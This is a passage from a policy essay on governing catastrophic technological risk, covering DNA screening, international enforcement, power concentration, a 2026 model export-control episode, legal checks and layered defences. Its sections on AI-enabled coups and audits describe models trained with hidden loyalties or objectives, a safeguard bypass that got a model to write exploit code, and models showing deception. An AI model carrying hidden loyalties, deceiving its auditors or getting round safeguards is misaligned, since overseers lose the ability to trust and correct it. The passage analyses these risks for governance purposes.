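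Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement also does not address private attackers, and neither government announced an agreement on DNA screening. Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December.

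ChinaTalk argues that DNA screening should be on the agenda because it requires less trust than arms control. Screening DNA orders does not weaken a country if its rival fails to do the same, whereas giving up missiles does if the rival secretly keeps them. Each country can therefore begin screening on its own and let the other see the results. Restrictions on AI models are harder to agree on, because a country that holds back its own may fall behind commercially and militarily.

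Mistrust could still limit cooperation between the two countries. Hopkins notes that rivalry discourages them from sharing information about suspicious customers. Such sharing would make it harder for a refused buyer to keep searching.

### How banking rules spread

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows how a small group of countries can get others to adopt customer checks. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It now has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. It has no treaty or police force and cannot fine anyone.

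FATF and its regional partners send assessors to examine each country's laws and how well they work. A country with serious weaknesses can go on a public "grey list" while it carries out an agreed plan to fix them, and the worst cases go on a "black list". Banks elsewhere may then ask more questions about payments to or from the country, or stop handling them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of its GDP on average. A government can therefore have a strong reason to comply even if it had no part in writing the rules.

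This has spread laws more successfully than it has stopped crime. In 2022 FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still struggled to apply them effectively. If Pol's estimate is right, criminals still keep nearly all their profits.

A similar club for DNA could list countries that do not require screening. Its members could stop their companies from selling synthesisers, enzymes and reagents to suppliers in those countries that do not screen orders. This would work only if the suppliers needed those imports, much as banks need access to dollars. A club without China would leave out about a third of the world's providers, and suppliers in listed countries might be able to buy equipment from China instead. It would also be unfair to punish a poor country for lacking rules if nobody had offered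 it money or software. A DNA club could improve on FATF by sending suppliers test orders to check that screening works, as well as checking that the law requires it.

### Who could make states comply?

World government is the most complete answer to Bostrom's problem, and probably the hardest to achieve. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work, with no state able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was running. Bostrom points out that a global institution would need power only over the few problems that could devastate civilisation, and could leave other matters to states. But a body that could force entry into any laboratory in the world would still be very powerful, and the wrong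 people might capture it.

In theory, a single dominant state could also impose these responses. Bostrom says that, for his hypothesis, it would be enough if one superpower could impose protective measures on everyone else in an emergency. Such a state would not need anyone's agreement, but it could make serious mistakes. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of claims that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and investigators later found no stockpiles. Also, no country can safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. The United States, currently the most obvious candidate for this role, opposes global AI rules and does not require screening for all DNA orders at home.

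Agreement among a few supplier countries is more realistic when an attacker needs something that is hard to make. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using material from a reactor that Canada had supplied, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on conditions for sales. Supplier agreements have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but have not stopped it. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan still built a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Such agreements would not help against "easy nukes", whose ingredients are widely available.

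The decentralised defence that Buterin favours requires the least agreement. A city that cleans its air protects its own residents, so it has a reason to act whatever other cities do. Where an affordable defence exists, this approach may achieve more than a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate, but it cannot replace cooperation against weapons for which there is no defence.

Waiting to see which response is needed could be a mistake. Bostrom notes that one reluctant country can delay a negotiation for decades, during which another may change its mind, while a new danger may leave only days to respond. Governments therefore need to agree in advance on general duties, such as screening orders and sharing warnings, that they can extend to a new danger without restarting negotiations.

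### Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson questions whether small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who in 2018 had found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. Sandberg found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equal by one measure of lethality per dollar, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

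This is good evidence against the idea that individuals had been growing steadily more dangerous before 2018. It is weaker evidence about the future, because Bostrom worries about a sudden discovery unlike any before it, and AI research agents hardly existed when Hanson wrote. Still, anyone who proposes permanent new powers for governments should have to show that the danger is both possible and near.

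Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law". Legal experts advise against changing the law because of one extreme case, and he thinks the same may apply to extreme scenarios about the future. Some of these scenarios favor more governance and others less, and they are very hard to weigh against each other. The version of Bostrom's paper that Hanson was answering said almost nothing about the disadvantages of stronger governance, partly because Bostrom considered them well known. Hanson replied that researchers who look for unappreciated advantages of stronger governance should also look for unappreciated disadvantages. The published version does discuss some disadvantages, including the risk that better social control would protect despotic regimes from rebellion.

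In another 2018 post, *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, Hanson suggests one such disadvantage: a world government could make a single decision that destroys everyone. Separate states are less likely to all make the same fatal mistake at once. Having separate states also helps with smaller mistakes. The European Union, Britain and the United States are each handling DNA screening differently. If one of them finds that its approach fails, it can copy a better one, which would be harder if the whole world had adopted the same rule. An agreement on minimum standards would preserve some of this variety, because countries could still try different ways of meeting or exceeding them.

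## Who gains power under each response, and what could restrain them?

A world authority strong enough to enforce every control would itself be dangerous, and other gatekeepers create the same problem on a smaller scale. Anyone who can refuse a scientist a tool or search a laboratory's records could use that power for reasons unrelated to preventing a catastrophe.

### Who decides

| Response | Who decides | What else they could do | How hard the power is to take back |
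|---|---|---|---|
| Company limits on AI research agents | AI company | Favour its partners, hold back rivals and learn what laboratories are working on | Fairly easy while customers can use other models, hard if one company is far ahead |
| Legal licences for AI research agents | Licensing body | Punish critics and protect established firms | Needs a new law or a court ruling, and licence holders may resist |
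| Customer checks | DNA supplier or laboratory operator | Exclude amateurs and exploit confidential designs | Easy while customers have other suppliers |
| Safeguards in machines | Manufacturer, or whoever authorises jobs | Overcharge for repairs or halt a laboratory's work | Hard for machines already sold |
| Structured transparency | Database keeper | Add new search targets | Easy in principle, but people may not notice the misuse |
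| Pervasive surveillance | Police and the government that directs them | Track opponents and journalists | Very hard |
| Global enforcement | World authority | Force states to obey on unrelated matters | Hardest, because no outside power remains |
| Defensive deployment | Makers and large buyers of defences | Overcharge and choose who gets protection first | Usually easy |

When people can go elsewhere, a gatekeeper has little power over them but also gives little protection against the dangerous ones. Making a control more effective therefore usually means closing off the alternatives, which makes everyone more dependent on the gatekeeper. Defences mostly avoid this trade-off.

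Powers are hardest to take back when the holder can use them against people who try. Police who can read an opposition party's messages, for example, can disrupt its campaign to limit police powers. A company that overcharges for air filters has no comparable way to protect itself.

Outsiders often cannot tell what purpose a restriction serves. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) gives an example from June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic notified users when the system passed a risky request to a weaker model, except when the request looked like an attempt to train another model on Fable's answers, known as distillation. Blocking distillation can keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it also protects a company from competitors. AI researchers objected to the secrecy, and within two days Anthropic apologised and made the switch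 visible.

### Seizing power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a state. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers were slow to carry out orders, and parliament voted down the declaration within hours. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

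Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier:

1. **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him, even when his orders are illegal.
2. **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into its models before the government and army adopt them. If those models helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
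3. **Exclusive access.** A few people could control AI far better than anyone else's and use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons.

Restricting access to AI research agents could make the third route easier. The leaders of the company that develops the agents would keep the full model while the public got a weaker one, and a government with the power to approve the company's customers could obtain the full model for itself.

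One objection is that exclusive access may not last long enough to take over a country, since open-weight models are only months behind. Davidson and colleagues reply that AI could speed up AI research so much that a small lead becomes a large one. A sudden coup is also harder because software cannot occupy a parliament building and armies may be slow to replace soldiers with machines. But the need for physical force would do less to stop an elected leader who gradually uses AI to watch opponents and replace independent officials.

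The argument depends on AI systems more capable and reliable than today's, so nobody can test it directly. But some of the precautions would require few resources. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI for coups, checks for secret loyalties, and sharing powerful systems among several independent bodies. Sharing does not require public release, so it need not conflict with keeping dangerous tools away from attackers. If a legislature, the courts' technical advisers and independent auditors had the same model as the president, he would lose much of his advantage.

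### A tyranny that lasts

*The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, considers what might happen after such a takeover. Caplan asked why the largest totalitarian states of the twentieth century, which tried to control nearly every part of their people's lives, did not last. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China became less extreme after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors had less faith in the system and could see that freer countries were richer.

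New technology or a world government could remove these weaknesses. Better surveillance could expose reformers inside the ruling party, and longer lifespans could postpone the choice of a successor. A world government would have no foreign army to fear, and its subjects could not compare it with a freer country.

Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He would lower this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25 per cent if only one remained. These figures are guesses, but they show how much protection he expects from having separate states.

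Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe a more durable version in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). A regime could store a detailed record of its goals in many places and have AI systems enforce them. The systems would not age and could check one another for changes. The researchers think such an institution could last for millions of years or more if no outside rival could disrupt it.

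In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This suggests that AI can help a regime keep order for a few years, but it is far from proof that AI could do so for a thousand years.

A regime could also fail for reasons that better technology would not fix. Its leaders could turn on one another, its AI systems could malfunction, and officials afraid to report bad news could let a disaster grow. A world government might also be a democratic federation that never becomes totalitarian. These possibilities are reasons to think lasting tyranny is less likely, but if it happened, people might never be able to correct the mistake.

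### How a safer policy can raise total risk

A policy can make mass destruction less likely and still make the long-term future worse. Humanity might recover from a disaster that killed 15 per cent of people, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but a lasting tyranny could permanently prevent better futures.

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a surveillance policy halves the chance of devastation this century but makes a lasting tyranny more likely. Suppose also that one devastation in five does permanent damage and, for simplicity, that devastation and tyranny never happen together.

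| Illustrative risk this century | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Devastation of any kind | 10% | 5% |
| Devastation with permanent damage | 2% | 1% |
| Lasting tyranny | 1% | 4% |
| Permanent loss from either cause | 3% | 5% |

The policy reduces the chance of devastation or lasting tyranny from 11 to 9 per cent, but it raises the chance of permanent loss from 3 to 5 per cent. It would lower the chance of permanent loss only if it added less than one percentage point to the risk of lasting tyranny. If every devastation were permanent, however, the policy would be worthwhile, because the chance of permanent loss would fall from 11 to 9 per cent.

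The example leaves out the possibility that frightened survivors of a catastrophe would accept a dictatorship. Preventing the catastrophe could therefore also protect their liberty. A full comparison would have to count the tyrannies a policy prevents as well as those it makes possible.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a power that few people knew the US government claimed to have, and signed a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model.

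Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The danger in this case was cyberattack, but a government could use the same power over a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality, it turned both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow flaw.

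Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately. The Commerce Department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for an order that also applies to users in Canada.

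Lawyers also disagreed about whether using a model counts as exporting it. A Fable user receives answers and never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government might reply that foreigners can use distillation to extract a model's abilities from its answers. But users can also, with difficulty, reverse-engineer a finished program, and the rules on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States do not cover finished programs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought there was at least a plausible legal framework, because some answers might be controlled information. But the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it.

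The department exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often. It also promised to give the government more early access to new models and their safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a customer with employees in Canada had sued the government but dropped the case once access returned. The lawsuit therefore never settled whether the order was legal.

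Supporters blamed the company. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted reluctantly. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness". If Sacks is right about the refusal, the government had few other quick options, because no law set out how to block an unsafe model.

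Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the order removed very little danger. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

Many critics accepted that a government should be able to block a dangerous model. Anthropic itself had called for such a power, under a fair process set out in law. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, concluded that officials now decide which models are too dangerous, with few limits on their interference. The Stimson Center argued that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies and diverts attention from fixing vulnerable software.

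Foreign governments and customers learned that they could lose access to an American model overnight. According to IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the episode a "wake-up call". CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, warned that the episode would send customers to Chinese open-weight models. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. A government that uses its control over AI too freely could likewise lose some of that control.

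Some people suspected political revenge, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Just Security noted that the government had not explained why it singled out one company. In October, Pentagon official Emil Michael said export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). None of this proves that the June order was a punishment, but a private letter with no detailed explanation made the suspicion hard to dispel.

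### Necessity and proportionality

Courts in many countries ask whether a measure serves a legitimate purpose, whether something milder would work and whether the harm outweighs the benefit. In 2014 the European Union's highest court used this test to strike down a law that made telecoms companies keep records of nearly everyone's communications, but several governments kept similar national laws. In 2024 the same court allowed companies, under strict conditions, to store internet addresses so that officials could identify people who illegally share copyrighted files.

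The test is weaker when the possible harm is extinction, because almost any intrusion looks proportionate beside Huemer's 100 million expected deaths. Judges should therefore also ask for evidence that the measure would reduce the danger. They can often decide more easily whether a milder measure would be enough. In the Fable case, the exemption for trusted partners came two weeks after the ban, which suggests that a narrower order might have been possible from the start.

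### Warrants

Officials who need a warrant must justify a search to a judge before they carry it out. From 1979 to 2012 the secret US court for foreign intelligence rejected 11 of about 33,900 applications. The court may have scrutinized applications more closely than its few rejections suggest, since its chief judge reported that nearly a quarter of applications in one three-month period changed substantially after the court examined them.

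The bigger weakness is that the judge usually hears only the government's side. In 2020 the US Justice Department's inspector general examined 29 FBI surveillance applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four, and the inspector general found apparent errors in all the other 25. A lawyer with security clearance could challenge the government's evidence on behalf of the person it wants to watch.

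### Appeals

Appeals can correct mistakes, but often too late. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form incorrectly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a doctoral student at Stanford University, on the US no-fly list. A court did not order the government to correct its records until 2014. A scientist who waited a decade for access to a research agent would lose much of a career.

Anthropic went to court to challenge the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a designation on constitutional and procedural grounds, while an appeals court upheld another. A large company can afford to fight in two courts at once, but a student or small laboratory would need a free, independent appeal decided within days or weeks.

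### Splitting control

An ordinary export licence goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the Anthropic letter did not go through this review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with its voluntary testing programme, Kessler said that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal". A single bureau can therefore pressure companies even when participation is officially voluntary.

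The same department can also block action that other parts of the government want. Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China’s access* reports that four of them wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping Chinese customers get restricted chips. The Commerce Department, which controls the list, did not add the company. Senator Cantwell also alleged that a 25 per cent fee on some chip sales to China gives the government a financial reason to approve them. Nobody has established that Megaspeed broke the rules, but the case shows why a body with a possible financial interest should not decide alone.

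Dividing power achieves little if one person can remove the people who hold it. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it too few members to carry out its main work. Emergencies also require speed, so one body could be allowed to act alone for a few days, after which its order would lapse unless a second body agreed.

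### Published rules and audits

Published rules let people see whether officials treat similar cases alike. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the technical features that make a model subject to control. Anthropic has proposed scoring each way of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Such a scale would have given both sides something definite to argue about in June, although AI companies should not write it alone.

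A law could also define the shutdown power explicitly. In July, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). A statutory power would be clearer than stretching export law, but it would be safer only if the law also specified what evidence officials need and who can overrule them.

Audits have sometimes changed behaviour. Government reviewers found that FBI staff had improperly searched a foreign intelligence database for information about Americans, including protesters and political donors. The FBI tightened its procedures, and searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023, although one unusually large batch made up more than half of the earlier figure.

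Auditors of AI systems need more access than ordinary customers have. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed. An auditor looking for the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear would probably need similar access to weights and training data. But these teams knew there was something to find, and whoever planted a loyalty in a real model would try harder to hide it.

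### Expiry dates

The export controls on Fable and Mythos were to stay in force until the Commerce Department changed or withdrew them, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. An expiry date would have forced officials to justify an extension, instead of leaving Anthropic to negotiate for the controls to be removed.

An expiry date makes a legislature decide again whether to keep an emergency power, but legislatures often renew these powers with little resistance. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the September 2001 attacks, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended the other two, including the one the government used to justify collecting phone records in bulk, until they lapsed in 2020.

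Even so, an expiry date could change the result of the illustrative calculation. Suppose the three percentage points that the policy adds to the risk of tyranny build up evenly over the century. Suppose also that all the devastation it prevents would have happened in the first 20 years, before good defences were ready. If the policy ended after 20 years, it would add only 0.6 points to the risk of tyranny, and the chance of a permanent loss would be 2.6 per cent, compared with 3 per cent without the policy and 5 per cent if it never ended.

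## Which responses suit which dangers, and how do they combine?

Warrants, appeals and expiry dates can limit a power, but a society needs that power only if the power would stop the danger it faces. For example, DNA screening may stop someone who has to order a virus's genes, but it does nothing about malicious software.

### Five features that matter

Governments can guard a scarce ingredient such as plutonium. If nothing is scarce, they have to notice the preparations, which is harder when the work is quick or easy to hide. Suppose police have a 2 per cent chance of noticing a project on any given day. They would catch about 97 per cent of projects that take six months, but only 18 per cent of those that take ten days. An AI research agent that speeds up the work would therefore make attackers harder to catch.

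Once an attack has begun, the value of a defence depends partly on how the harm spreads. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg) distinguishes harm that cascades from harm that is huge from the start. An epidemic spreads from person to person, so people have many chances to slow it, and acting early helps most. An asteroid strike leaves no such chance, so people have to prevent it or prepare for it.

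Finally, screening lists and most vaccines work only if someone knows about the danger in advance.

### Four cases

The table applies these features to the six responses.

| Response | Pathogen made from ordered DNA | Software attack | Weapon made from common materials | Danger nobody has described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting AI research agents | Helps until similar models are freely available | Gains some months | Helps only until the method is public | May slow its discovery |
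| Checking customers | Helps | Does nothing | Does nothing | Helps only if the attacker needs a supplier that checks |
| Safeguards in laboratory machines | Help | Do nothing | Do nothing | Limits on the number of tests may slow the search |
| Structured transparency | Helps with known hazards | Helps a little while attackers use hosted AI models | Does almost nothing | Does almost nothing |
| Pervasive surveillance | May help | Helps little unless it covers every computer | May help if preparation is slow and visible | Helps only if the work looks suspicious |
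| Defensive deployment | Helps, especially if the pathogen is airborne | Helps most | May do little | Helps only if a general defence happens to work |

The pathogen gives defenders the most opportunities to intervene. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a computer design into physical material. The attacker also needs time in a laboratory, and clean air could still save lives if every check failed. The paper divides responsibility among eight kinds of organisation, including AI developers, DNA suppliers, research funders and public health agencies. So many narrower options make pervasive surveillance hard to justify in this case.

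The main defence against a software attack is to repair flaws before attackers can use them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, thinks developers might be the main users of AI that finds flaws, and would repair them first. But he warns that developers could be overwhelmed if many serious flaws were found at once.

A weapon made from common materials, such as Bostrom's "easy nukes", leaves the fewest options. Restricting AI research agents might delay its discovery, but once the method was public, only surveillance could stop a determined attacker. No known technology lets one person destroy a city with common materials, so this case for surveillance is still hypothetical.

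Governments have only general measures, such as limits on experiments and broad defences, against a danger that nobody has described. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also recommend strengthening humanity's resilience, meaning its ability to recover after a global catastrophe. Stored food and self-sufficient communities could help survivors of many disasters. Researchers disagree about how much purpose-built shelters would add, because isolated peoples and submarine crews might survive anyway.

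### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an attacker must pass three checks, each of which stops 90 per cent of attempts. If the checks fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all fail on the same attempts, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single check.

The gap widens with more layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten such checks would let through one attempt in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one in ten if the failures always coincided. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers without saying how much protection each one adds.

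Real checks usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose each check stops 90 per cent of all attempts, but some attempts get past every check, and the checks fail independently on the rest.

| Share of attempts in the blind spot | Attempts that get past all three checks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 93 |
| 5% | About 1 in 20 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 |

With even a 1 per cent blind spot, about 11 times as many attempts get past the three checks as the simple multiplication suggests. A fourth check with the same blind spot would reduce the share of successful attempts only from 1.07 to 1.01 per cent. A much weaker fourth check that stopped half of all attempts, including half of those in the blind spot, would reduce it to 0.54 per cent. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often favour safety methods that fail in different circumstances, even if each is less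 reliable.

Multiplying the failure rates also assumes that the attacker has to pass every check. Someone who can either order DNA or make it on a benchtop machine needs only one of those routes to work. If the checks on each route independently stop 90 per cent of attempts, trying both raises the chance of success from 10 to 19 per cent.

Extra checks also burden honest people. If three checks each wrongly refuse 3 per cent of honest applicants, and their mistakes are independent, about 9 per cent will fail at least one. If the mistakes coincide, the same 3 per cent will fail all three. An amateur biologist with no institutional affiliation could easily be among them.

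Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the same kind of multiplication to decide where to spend money. They write the chance that a danger causes extinction as c × g × e, where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone. Halving any of these halves the total, so money should go first to whichever is cheapest to halve. As the cheap improvements to one factor run out, money does more good on the others, so they usually recommend spreading a large budget across prevention, response and resilience.

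### Why checks fail together

Checks that rely on the same information tend to make the same mistakes. Chan and colleagues trace several weaknesses of DNA screening to the fact that it looks for sequences similar to known hazards. Three screening programs that work this way may all miss the same new design. A check on the customer could still catch the order, because it does not depend on recognising the sequence.

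One decision can also disable several safeguards at once. Chan and colleagues point out that when a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, block outputs or withdraw access. They also note that an insider can get around identity checks, authorisation and monitoring. A laboratory that gives one person control of all three is much less protected than a list of its safeguards would suggest.

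AI systems that supervise one another can also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai examined seven methods for making AI systems behave safely and seven conditions in which those methods might fail. Three of the cheapest methods shared almost all their weaknesses because they depend on the same basic training process. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and it concerns unsafe AI behaviour more than human misuse. But it is a reason for a laboratory not to use copies of one model to review the customer, the experiment and the DNA order.

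A crisis can weaken several normally independent safeguards at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the 1977 runway collision in Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted aircraft to Tenerife, and the congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. A war could likewise interrupt cooperation between police forces, delay vaccine deliveries and draw officials away from inspections.

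Attackers also look for gaps, so their attempts will not be a random sample of possible attacks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that layered defence is unlikely to be enough on its own because it focuses on preventing accidents. Testers therefore need to try to defeat the whole system, since testing each check separately would not reveal a blind spot that the checks share. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends layers that protect different parts of a system in different ways, instead of adding more protection at the entrance.

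### Rules that tighten after a warning sign

A government that does not want to impose costly controls for a danger that may never arrive could adopt an if-then commitment, which requires specified safeguards once an AI model has a specified ability. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents this as a way to contain dangerous expertise without imposing safeguards on models that do not pose the risk.

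Karnofsky calls the specified ability a tripwire. His six candidates include helping a non-expert make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, and greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws. He looks for abilities that might appear fairly soon and could plausibly cause tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He would reserve tripwires for costly or difficult safeguards, since governments and companies can adopt quick, cheap ones as soon as a risk seems plausible. By that reasoning, they should adopt basic DNA screening without waiting for a tripwire to be reached.

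Researchers could test for the weapons tripwire by running a trial like the 2025 one with novices, using a safe task about as difficult as making a weapon to avoid publishing a recipe. This works for known kinds of weapon because the public already knows they exist, so naming the ability reveals little.

A destructive discovery is much harder to use as a tripwire. A commitment to act when an AI system finds "a new way to kill millions" is too vague to test, but naming a particular mechanism might give someone the idea. Testing can also create dangerous information. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked recent physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified material. They produced a plausible design, which the government classified.

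One compromise would be to publish the level of harm that triggers action and let a small, independent group keep the technical details. Chan and colleagues describe how a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing a model's weights, that the model achieved a stated result on a specified test. The proof could not rule out other dangerous abilities, and it would take a great deal of computing for a large biological model.

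Overseers could also use harmless discoveries as a warning sign. If AI research agents began making and confirming important findings in safe fields without human help, governments could tighten controls on riskier experiments. Using this sign would reveal nothing about weapons, but it would often lead governments to tighten controls when no dangerous discovery was near.

Publicising a danger can help when the technology is still very difficult to make and other scientists need to know what to avoid, as with mirror life. Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural living things, and scientists fear that immune systems might fail to recognise them. Nobody has made such an organism, but Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that mirror bacteria may be possible within decades. In December 2024, scientists publicly called for a moratorium on the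 research. Such publicity would be reckless for a weapon that a reader could make the next day.

A warning may also come too late. If a safeguard takes a year to install but open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, the tripwire has to trigger well before the dangerous ability appears. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* includes the objection that a conditional treaty would let countries race right up to the danger point and hope they could stop.

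They might also decide not to stop. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines that people had promised in 2020 to pause AI development if models showed signs of deception, and argues that models have since shown such signs. The example illustrates how a sign that seems alarming in advance can become familiar by the time it appears. A binding commitment should therefore specify who decides whether a model has crossed the line and what happens automatically if it has.

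### Two additions to Bostrom's proposals

Bostrom focuses on stronger policing and global governance. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, proposes two additions: finding out in advance which technologies would create vulnerabilities, and studying the people who might want to use them.

Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn makes invention look almost random. Technologies depend on earlier technologies, so researchers could map those connections, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game that shows what a player must invent first. They could combine expert surveys, patent analysis and computer models to identify dangerous branches. Society could then steer research away from those branches before it needed to monitor everyone.

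Ćirković answers the possible objection that technology is too complex to map by citing famous predictions of impossibility that turned out to be wrong, such as Orville Wright's claim that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. These examples also count against his proposal, because they show how badly experts can misjudge the future of their own fields. A partial map could still be useful for branches of technology that depend on visible, difficult steps, such as mirror life.

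Publishing the map could give attackers a guide, a danger Ćirković does not discuss. He notes that H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about nuclear war inspired Szilard, who later thought of the chain reaction. A detailed map could likewise inspire someone with worse intentions, so its makers would need to keep some branches secret.

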